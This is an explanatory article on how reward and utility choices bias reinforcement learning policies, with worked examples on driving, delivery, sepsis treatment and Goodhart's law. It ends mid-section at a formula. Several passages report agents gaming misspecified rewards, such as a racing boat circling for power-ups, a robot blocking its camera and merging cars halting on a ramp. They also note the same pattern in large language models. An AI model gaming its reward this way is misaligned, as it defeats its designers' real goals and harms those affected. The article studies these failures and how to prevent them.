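# Sources of bias in reward and utility specification for reinforcement learning agents

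## What does a designer specify, and when is the specification biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and a reward function outputs a number, the reward. The sum of the rewards over an episode (one drive, one game, one course of treatment) is the return. Designers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximize the expected return.

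The designer therefore never writes the behaviour directly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, gives the example of a video app. A programmer could write a rule by hand, such as showing each user recent videos on the topic that user most often watches to the end. With reinforcement learning, the programmer only chooses a reward, such as total watch time, and the algorithm finds the rule. The behaviour learned depends on the reward, the training algorithm and luck, although *MLREF* (2026), a paper on designing rewards with language models, claims that the choice of reward function entirely determines it because the reward is the only signal specific to the task. That claim is closer to true of the policy that would score best if training worked perfectly. That policy depends on the whole specification, meaning everything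 the designer fixes: the rewards, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and, where there are several goals, a utility function.

Most real tasks have several goals. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward function outputs a vector with one number per objective, and the utility function combines the returns on all objectives into a single number that can be used to compare policies. The most common utility function is a weighted sum, known as linear scalarisation.

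### A driving example

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024), a review of the field from an ethical perspective, describes a self-driving car whose passenger is short of money, in no hurry and prone to back pain. The passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, cost saving 0.5 and comfort 0.4. The car approaches a speed bump and can brake or accelerate. Braking earns the reward vector (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1), so its score is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.1 = 1. Accelerating earns (5, −0.2, −1), which gives a score of 0, so the car should brake.

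Now swap the weights on speed and comfort and leave everything else alone.

| Action | Speed | Cost saving | Comfort | Score with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Accelerate | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

The road, the car and the learning algorithm are the same in both columns, but the better action is different. A smaller change than fully swapping the weights is enough to change which action is better. With the weight on cost held at 0.5, the two actions score equally when the weight on speed is about 0.22.

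Without weights there is no ranking at all here, since accelerating is better for speed and braking is better for the other two objectives. The same is true of whole policies. Those that no other policy matches on every objective and beats on at least one form the Pareto front, and it takes a utility function to choose among them. (The example scores a single step, whereas an agent in training compares returns over an episode. For a weighted sum the order of operations makes no difference, because weighting each step and adding up gives the same total as adding up and then weighting.)

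### The choices in order

Before an agent acts, its designer chooses the objectives, their weights, how each is measured and on what scale, the form of the utility function, the time horizon, and whose interests count.

A designer first specifies the objectives. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) recommends listing every aim of the task and asking why each one matters, until only fundamental aims remain. For example, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time, and driving smoothly matters because it spares the passenger discomfort. The list can be long. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) names progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passenger's experience, effects on people outside the car, pollution and the climate. The speed-bump example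 has three objectives, which do not include safety.

Each objective then needs a measurement that a sensor or log can supply. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a proxy for collisions. That is reasonable for a crash into a wall, but a heavy car that knocks down a cyclist may show little of either.

The scale of each reward component can decide the outcome. Suppose the speed component in the example was in metres per second and an engineer converts it to kilometres per hour, which multiplies it by 3.6. With the passenger's original weights, braking now scores about 0.90 and accelerating 1.30, so the car accelerates over the bump even though the weights are unchanged. A weight has meaning only together with the unit it applies to. Weights of 0.1 on speed and 0.4 on comfort make four units of speed worth one unit of comfort. Even a designer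 who is happy with that exchange rate cannot infer the resulting behaviour from it. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that doubling the reward for power output in a power plant will not necessarily double the output, because the relation between weights and results may well be non-linear.

The designer also chooses the form of the utility function, and a weighted sum is only one option. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery company that must not neglect either of two large clients. If the company makes ten deliveries, a plain sum scores 10 whether all ten go to client A or five go to each client. If the utility is instead the smaller of the two clients' totals, the first plan scores 0 and the second scores 5. The sum cannot express the company's concern about losing a client, however well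 the agent is trained.

The planning horizon determines how far ahead an agent considers consequences. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* describes an autonomous vehicle that may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign if its horizon is too short. If the horizon is too long, the vehicle may crawl below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles ahead. Engineers often treat the discount factor as a given part of the problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it is better seen as part of the definition of utility, since two agents with different discount factors can have different best policies for the same environment.

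Last, the designer chooses whose interests the numbers reflect. For driving, Knox and colleagues count among the stakeholders passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and society at large. The weight each deserves may differ between manufacturers and regions, and even for the same car in different contexts, so the ideal might be several reward functions rather than one. In the speed-bump example, only the passenger's interests have a weight. This choice comes last in the list only because designers seldom make it explicitly, though it logically comes before the choice of objectives.

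### Four meanings of "bias"

Deschamps and colleagues discussed bias in a single paragraph. They advised developers using single-policy methods, which fix the utility function before training and learn one policy for it, to consider potential biases in how they construct that function. (Multi-policy methods learn a set of policies and postpone the choice.) The only example they gave was the gap economists find between people's revealed and true preferences, which they expected to increasingly limit user satisfaction as algorithms improve. They said their review did not discuss the matter further, and they did not define "bias", which has at least four meanings in the related literature.

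Statisticians call an estimate biased when it is off on average. An agent makes many estimates, chiefly of its expected return, and any of them can be wrong even when the specification is sound. Hayes and colleagues describe a household robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be an error of estimation. But if the 0.5% is accurate and too small a risk to justify losing the vase, the utility function is at fault.

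In machine learning, "bias" can also mean a preference built in deliberately to make learning easier. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined several such devices, including reward clipping, which cuts every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. After clipping, rewards of 2 and 100 count the same, so an agent prefers two small rewards to one large one. In many games this does little harm. Discounting more heavily than the task requires can even produce policies with higher undiscounted scores. Still, when Hessel and colleagues replaced the hand-made devices with components that adapt during training, the agent stayed competitive across 57 Atari games and did much better than the Atari-tuned version on a separate suite of 28 control tasks.

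A push of this kind belongs to the present subject only if it changes the best policy. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) starts from the fact that many reward functions induce the same optimal behaviour and differ only in how fast an agent learns it. Choosing among them is harmless. Shortening the planning horizon, however, introduces a bias because it modifies the objective, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

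In public debate, "bias" usually means unfairness to a group, as in the controversy over algorithms that predict reoffending and appear to treat racial groups differently. This meaning is related to the statistical one. In *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, Stinson (2025) aims to show how statistical biases can lead to morally important ones.

The broadest meaning covers the other three. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a similar account but requires the deviation to be systematic. The review of Kelly's *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a person who always makes the same slip in long division deviates systematically from a standard but is mistaken, not biased. On this view, a referee who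 misapplies a rule to both teams equally often is likewise incompetent rather than biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-accusing sense of the word that Kelly relies on.

The broad meaning is the useful one for reward design, even though the objection is a good one about ordinary English, because a dropped minus sign and a prejudice against cyclists can produce the same repeated misbehaviour in a car. Specification bias is therefore a systematic difference, caused by the specification, between the policy that scores best and the policy that is best by a stated reference standard. The word "systematic" excludes a single unlucky training run, and "caused by the specification" excludes cases where the agent failed to learn what the reward function rewarded.

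A claim that a system is biased can't be checked unless it states the standard, because the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London give the example of a car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It may show no bias when measured against driving in Pittsburgh, but it will when measured against driving in the whole United States. In the speed-bump example, the weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 are exactly right by the standard of the passenger with back pain. By the standard of a passenger in a hurry, who holds the swapped weights, they lead to an action worth 0.25 when one worth 1.80 was available, a loss of 1.55.

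Formal work on reward design defines the standard separately from the reward function that the agent optimises. *MLREF* uses a 2010 formulation of the reward design problem, in which a separate fitness function evaluates the trained policy and the designer looks for the reward function whose policy has the highest fitness. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly distinguishes the reward function that represents the designer's true preferences from the proxy that the agent optimises. This notation is helpful, though it can make the problem look more solved than it is. A research benchmark comes with a fitness function, but somebody has to write one for a car on a public road, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a utility function conforms to its stakeholders' interests.

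### Errors and contested choices

If the reference standard is the designer's own intent, any departure from it is an error that can be checked. In the change of units above, the designer wanted a gentle ride but the car accelerates over speed bumps, and a few lines of arithmetic show why. One can also ask the designer whether they meant to exchange four units of speed for one of comfort. Agreement among people can serve as a standard too. If everyone prefers one drive to another but the reward function ranks them the other way round, Knox and colleagues consider the reward function flawed, whatever its designer intended.

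Abel et al. (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function, which depends only on the current step and not on the history. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its designer would accept "left at both" or "right at both" but no mixture. For both acceptable policies to earn the maximum reward, left and right must be equally good at each junction, so going left and then right also earns the maximum. The designer's intent is clear and consistent, but the reward function can express it only if the robot's description of its situation includes the earlier turn.

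Other disputes concern the standard itself, such as whether the comfort of one passenger with a bad back should outweigh the time of the ten drivers behind. Facts help to narrow the question, since a delay of two seconds is easier to excuse than one of two minutes, but people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the weight. Danks and London describe such questions as value-laden and often impossible to resolve by technology alone, and *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* makes the same point about competing interests in neighbourhoods, cities and social media. A test can show which trade-off a specification makes, but not that the trade-off is right.

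*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that, in policy and advocacy, calling an algorithm biased imposes a particular moral conception on other people, along with demands that they repair the system or compensate its victims, and that these demands need a public justification. That seems right for contested choices. The argument is much weaker for errors, since a designer whose car does the opposite of what they intended has no competing moral conception to defend. In practice, contested choices and errors get mixed up, because a single number, the weight on speed, may be both in the wrong unit and morally disputed.

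Equal weights do not make a specification neutral, because the trade-off they produce depends on the units used for each objective. If speed, cost saving and comfort each get a weight of one third, braking scores 0.70 and accelerating about 1.27, so the car speeds over the bump. If speed is measured in a unit twice as large, the speed figures shrink to −0.2 for braking and 2.5 for accelerating, and equal weights favour braking. Leaving out a disputed objective is no more neutral, since that is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

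Letting the user decide comes closer to a remedy. Hayes and colleagues object that hand-built rewards let engineers make decisions that belong to others, such as a government in the case of a reservoir, and Vamplew and colleagues want the end user to make the final choice among policies. But the engineer still chooses the objectives and how to measure them. If a passenger can only weigh speed, cost and comfort, they cannot express a concern for cyclists.

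## How does the choice of what to reward bias a policy?

If a car's reward contains nothing about cyclists, passing one with two metres to spare earns the same score as passing with twenty centimetres, so any other gain decides which the agent prefers. For example, if the reward gives any weight to speed and the close pass saves a tenth of a second, the close pass scores higher, however dangerous it is for the cyclist.

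The damage can be large when effort is limited and each task brings diminishing returns. Suppose a caretaker robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning floors and testing smoke alarms, and the value of each job is the square root of the hours spent on it. Five hours on each is best, with a total value of 4.47. If the reward counts only clean floors, the robot spends all ten hours on them, for a true value of 3.16. Moving the last hour from alarms to floors does the most harm, because it raises the value of the floors only from 3 to 3.16 and cuts the value of the alarms from 1 to 0.

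Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally in 2020 that, given diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low (as described by Skalse, Howe and colleagues in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, 2022). The robot's loss has a limit because a square root cannot fall below zero. If the value of the alarm tests were the logarithm of the hours, it would fall without limit as the hours approached zero.

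A proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the one that matters, leaves things out less visibly. The reward gives zero weight to whatever makes the two quantities differ, as when a video service rewards watch time instead of satisfaction. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small simulated world in which the reward comes from a cheap sensor instead of the cleaning itself. A standard deep Q-network, an agent that estimates the value of each action with a neural network, found two ways to exploit the difference without prompting. Because the world was built to contain this gap, the result shows that an agent can find such a gap through ordinary training, but it does not show how common these gaps are.

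### Proxies and more capable agents

For years most of the evidence was anecdotal. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course, and a robot placed itself between a camera and the object it was meant to grasp, which fooled the system that supplied its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each of four simulated tasks, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, trained agents on the proxy alone and then scored them on the true reward.

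In the traffic task, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it doses insulin every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

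Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A proxy has the wrong weights if it contains the right objectives but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, a proxy that gives acceleration too little weight penalizes carbon emissions too little. A proxy has the wrong concept (they call this "ontological" misspecification) if it uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as measuring congestion by average speed when the true reward uses average commute time. It has the wrong scope if it measures over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

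| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weights | No | No |
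| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, over a range of two to four orders of magnitude. As networks grew, the proxy reward typically rose, while on five of the nine proxies the true reward fell. On four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the cases were few and the researchers devised them all.

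In the merging task, behaviour shifted suddenly as the networks grew. Small networks learned to bring the self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Because cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, this raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. In a hypothetical case, nineteen cars at 30 metres per second and one at a standstill average 28.5, which is higher than the average for twenty cars at 27. No sign of the change could be seen in the small networks' behaviour, so Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would not catch every such failure.

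Two of the five failures depend on a disputable standard. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political cost of restricting people before they could see much sign of infection. Many public health officials would call the early restrictions good policy. In the glucose task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed prices of 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, so extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so, and the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A doctor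 might well treat medical risk as the true reward and expected cost as the proxy.

An agent can become more capable without a larger network, through finer control, better information or longer training. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant. More testing in the pandemic task, which gave the agent better information, also slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised and then lowered the true reward, even though the study's table of nine proxies lists that kind of flaw as harmless. But a flawed proxy can still lead to the right skill. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

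Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined and found it negative in only one environment, the merging task with average speed as the proxy. Reward hacking, their term for gaming a misspecified reward, also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was usually lower for trained policies than for policies from the first 1% of training. A correlation measured on the current policy is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will behave after further optimisation.

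They also tried to spot bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted one. On at least one of five tests, each of the three detectors had less than a 60% chance of ranking a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give a 50% chance.

The networks in these experiments were tiny by later standards. In one version of the merging task, the trusted policy had a single hidden layer of four units. Some later work on stronger optimisers is theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently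 limited, however, some proxy with only modest information can improve on the status quo. The theorem fits the rise and fall that Pan and colleagues saw, but it does not specify the capability at which a given reward will fail. For large language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training but stops doing so as outputs become less familiar.

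### Rewards for treating sepsis

Pan and colleagues could measure the gap between the proxy and true rewards because they had defined both. In a hospital, nobody has a definition of the true reward, and researchers working on the same disease have chosen quite different proxies.

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the best doses. Since an agent cannot safely experiment on patients, researchers train it on the records of past patients. The agent often chooses among five dose levels for each treatment, which gives 25 possible combinations.

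The best-known system, the "AI Clinician" of Komorowski and colleagues (2018), used 90-day mortality as its outcome, as *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) notes. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that this design gives +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. This reward is simple and hard to misread, but it ignores everything about a patient's course except survival. A patient who recovers fully and one who leaves hospital severely disabled both earn +100. The reward is also hard to learn from, because the outcome comes long after the decisions and does not show which of them mattered.

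Other researchers therefore added rewards along the way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used two indicators: the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. With the coefficients that *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* reports, the reward for each step is

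−0.025 (if SOFA is above zero and unchanged) − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At the end of the patient's stay in intensive care, the agent receives +15 for survival and −15 for death. The designers kept the intermediate rewards small so that they would not eclipse this final one.

If lactate is in its usual unit, millimoles per litre, a fall of one unit earns 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, while a fall of one SOFA point earns 0.125. One unit of lactate is therefore worth about twelve SOFA points, half the entire scale, which few doctors would guess. The tanh term also rewards a gradual fall in lactate more than it penalises a sudden rise of the same size. If lactate jumps by three units in one step, the agent loses 1.99, but if it then falls by one unit in each of the next three steps, the agent gains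 4.57. The agent has earned a net 2.58 from the lactate term (ignoring discounting), although the patient's lactate is back where it started. The final reward is also too narrow, since it counts a patient who dies a week after leaving intensive care as a success.

The SOFA score is also an odd choice of reward because it reflects the treatment as well as the patient's condition. Its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The agent chooses that dose, so it can lower the score and earn reward by cutting the dose before the patient's condition has improved.

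*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a reward tied more closely to survival. It trains a network to predict the probability of death from the patient's current observations and rewards each fall in the logarithm of the odds of death. The logarithm spreads out probabilities that would otherwise vary little, but it can also change which treatment earns the most reward. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of dying. Treatment A reduces the risk to 10% for certain and earns 0.81. Treatment B reduces it to 1% in half of cases and raises it to 25% in the rest, which earns 1.46 on average. B earns more, although 13 patients in 100 would die under B and only 10 under A.

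Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, define seven more reward functions from different combinations of clinical indicators. They warn that the indicators in existing guidelines reflect short-term effects that may not correlate with eventual mortality. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) makes the same point about keeping blood pressure at a target level.

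In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained policies under different rewards on the records of the same 7,956 patients. They compared a log-odds reward for 30-day mortality with long-term rewards that combined survival time and the SOFA score at the end of the stay in various proportions. The learned policies were sensitive to the choice of reward, but also to the length of a time step, the description of the patient's history, the network architecture and even the random starting point of training. Some of the difference between policies trained under different rewards would therefore appear between two runs with the same reward, and that part is not specification bias.

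Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, isolated the effect of the reward more carefully by keeping the algorithm, network and training settings fixed across 25,370 intensive care stays. They had a language model grade each patient's whole course of illness from 1 to 5 using the discharge summary, then learned a reward that ranked better-graded courses higher. Compared with policies trained on outcome-based rewards, the resulting policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with similar mortality. This result would be expected if training on the simpler rewards had worsened recovery without improving survival. The evidence is indirect, however, because no patient was treated by any of these policies. The comparison also favors the learned reward, because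 it measures recovery and the grades already took recovery into account.

The grades also contain value judgements. Death after a long, largely irreversible illness gets a 2, survival in a near-terminal state a 3, survival with lasting disability a 4 and a good recovery a 5. The method turns differences between grades into target differences in reward, so it treats the step from death to near-terminal survival as equal to the step from lasting disability to good recovery. Three clinicians checked whether they would give 150 of the summaries the same grades, but they used the same scale, so the check did not test whether the steps between grades are the right size.

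### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxy rewards are safe to optimise, whatever the search method. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ has a higher expected return than π under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a policy change that raises expected proxy return never lowers expected true return.

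"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2). Rough weights can also be harmless. Rewarding each room equally is safe when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3).

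None of these cases is safe once the robot may act at random. For example, the proxy that omits only the kitchen gives 0.9 to a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.9, and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen. The true values are 0.9 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each reward's weight is how often the policy takes that action in that situation, with later visits discounted. When policies can change a little in every direction, and two such sums vary across policies but rank them differently, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering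 only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy does not help, because small changes in every direction are still possible among them.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a minor gap in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward that isn't constant ranks the policies in one order or its exact reverse. The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. Such an agent can prefer the worse of two policies even with the right reward, and restricting it to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety in general.

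The definition is probably too strict to guide a designer, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. It treats a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies wrongly, including policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but an agent learning to wash dishes is not going to find a way to do that. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the resulting policy is harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give a more practical definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Hacking then occurs only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For sepsis, the natural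 reference would be what doctors do now.

### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies by blending in more and more of a second random reward, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimisation than at some earlier point. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a human designer's proxy will fail.

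A courier robot with only two relevant quantities illustrates their geometric explanation. Let x be the change from today in the number of parcels it delivers per hour, and y the change in the number of minutes it spends at each door. Better route planning lets the robot deliver two more parcels per hour, but each further parcel takes two minutes from every doorstep visit, so 2x + y ≤ 4. Suppose also that visits can be shortened by at most two minutes, so y ≥ −2.

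The company rewards only parcels (x), but customers care equally about parcels and time at the door (y), so the true value is x + y. Training starts at (0, 0) and increases only x until it reaches the limit at (2, 0), raising the true value from 0 to 2. After that, it can gain parcels only by moving along the limit to (3, −2). This raises the proxy from 2 to 3 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.

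In the general theory, each policy is a point whose coordinates are visit counts, and the possible policies fill a many-sided solid. Each reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which return increases fastest. If the angle between the arrows for the training reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training improves the true reward at first. Each time the policy's path meets a face of the solid, it must turn, and one of the turns may lead away from the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller.

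Karwowski and colleagues prove that a designer who knows an upper bound on the angle can avoid the fall by stopping training early, when the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled drops below the sine of that bound times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the courier example, the angle is 45 degrees and the arrow's length is 1, so the threshold is about 0.71. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to (2, 0) and 0.45 along the limit, so the rule stops training at (2, 0), where the true value peaks.

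Because the rule must prevent a fall under every true reward within that angle, it can stop training while the true value is still rising. Suppose customers actually dislike having a robot at the door, so the true value is x − y. The angle is still 45 degrees and training still stops at (2, 0), with a true value of 2, although continuing to (3, −2) would have raised it to 5. In the experiments, early stopping prevented the fall every time but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach and trains the policy against a whole set of plausible rewards that correlate with the true one.

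The guarantee also fails to hold if the designer underestimates the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgement or another expensive measurement of the true reward. For the sepsis rewards, that would mean finding out how organ scores and survival diverge under treatments that doctors have rarely or never given.

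## What is decided when one utility function is fixed before training?

Even a company that measures every objective perfectly has to decide how much of one objective to give up for more of another. A single-policy method requires that decision before training, whereas with a multi-policy method it is made afterward, when someone chooses among the learned policies.

The earlier example of a delivery company with two large clients shows how much is decided when the utility function is fixed before training. The clients are North and South, and the company's vans can run any of three policies. Policy A makes ten deliveries a day to North and one to South, policy B makes five to each, and policy C makes one to North and ten to South.

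Each policy π has a value vector V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the vector of rewards at step t, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over chance events. Without discounting, the three value vectors are (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). Switching from any of these policies to another gains deliveries for one client and loses some for the other, so all three are on the Pareto front, and the company needs a utility function u to choose among them.

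### Weights that skip the middle

A linear utility function has the form u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. If North's weight is w and South's is 1 − w, the scores are

A: 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w

B: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

C: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w

The scores of A and C always add up to 11, so the better of the two is at least 5.5 whatever w is, and B, which scores 5, never wins. If the utility is instead the smaller of the two clients' totals, B wins with 5, because A and C score 1 each.

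Suppose an engineer tunes the weights by trial and error. With a weight of 0.49 on South, the vans run policy A and people in South complain. The engineer raises the weight to 0.51, and the vans run policy C and people in North complain. No weight in between produces a balanced service, although the vans could provide one. Hayes and colleagues call this method semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that a few trial settings produce. The first acceptable policy may be far from the best available.

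On a graph with North's deliveries on one axis and South's on the other, B lies below the line joining A and C. If B made six deliveries to each client, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 4/9 and 5/9. A small difference in the balanced route's efficiency therefore determines whether any weighted sum can select it. Deschamps and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a car that trades speed against comfort, where one policy on the Pareto front is not selected by any weights.

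Whether excluding B is a specification bias depends on the reference standard. If every delivery earns the same fee and neither client would ever leave, the plain sum is right and B is the worst of the three, with 10 deliveries against 11. Hayes and colleagues note that a linear utility function suits goods that a company buys and sells on an open market, since the prices serve as weights. But if South will cancel its contract after a day with one delivery, the company should run B. No weighted sum ranks B first, because it gives North's tenth delivery the same weight as its first.

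Engineers use weighted sums even where they have reason to doubt that objectives trade off at a constant rate. Wind farm operators must balance power output against turbine wear, and Hayes and colleagues expect the relation between control actions and maintenance costs to be complex. Wind farm controllers still often use a weighted sum, with weights based on the operators' expertise.

A change of units can change the result here, as it did at the speed bump. With equal weights of 1, A and C tie at 11. If South's warehouse logs deliveries in pairs, South's figures are halved and A wins with 10.5, against 7.5 for B and 6 for C.

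Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, and it can fail in a worse way. Suppose the company counts North's deliveries one by one but South's in parcels, at six parcels per delivery. The value vectors become (10, 6), (5, 30) and (1, 60), and their minimums are 6, 5 and 1. The company chose the minimum to protect whichever client it was neglecting, but the mismatched units make it select A, which gives South only one delivery a day. The company can easily fix this by counting deliveries for both clients. Speed and comfort, however, have no common unit until somebody decides how much of one equals how much of the other, so a designer who takes the minimum of the two has also made that decision, usually without noticing.

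### Fair on average or fair every day

The company could also flip a coin each morning and run A on heads and C on tails. Over many days, each client would average 5.5 deliveries a day, more than under B. But each day, one client would receive only one delivery.

Whether the coin flip is better than B depends on when the company applies the utility function. One option is to average the returns first and then take the utility of the average, a criterion known as scalarised expected returns (SER):

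SER: u( E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] )

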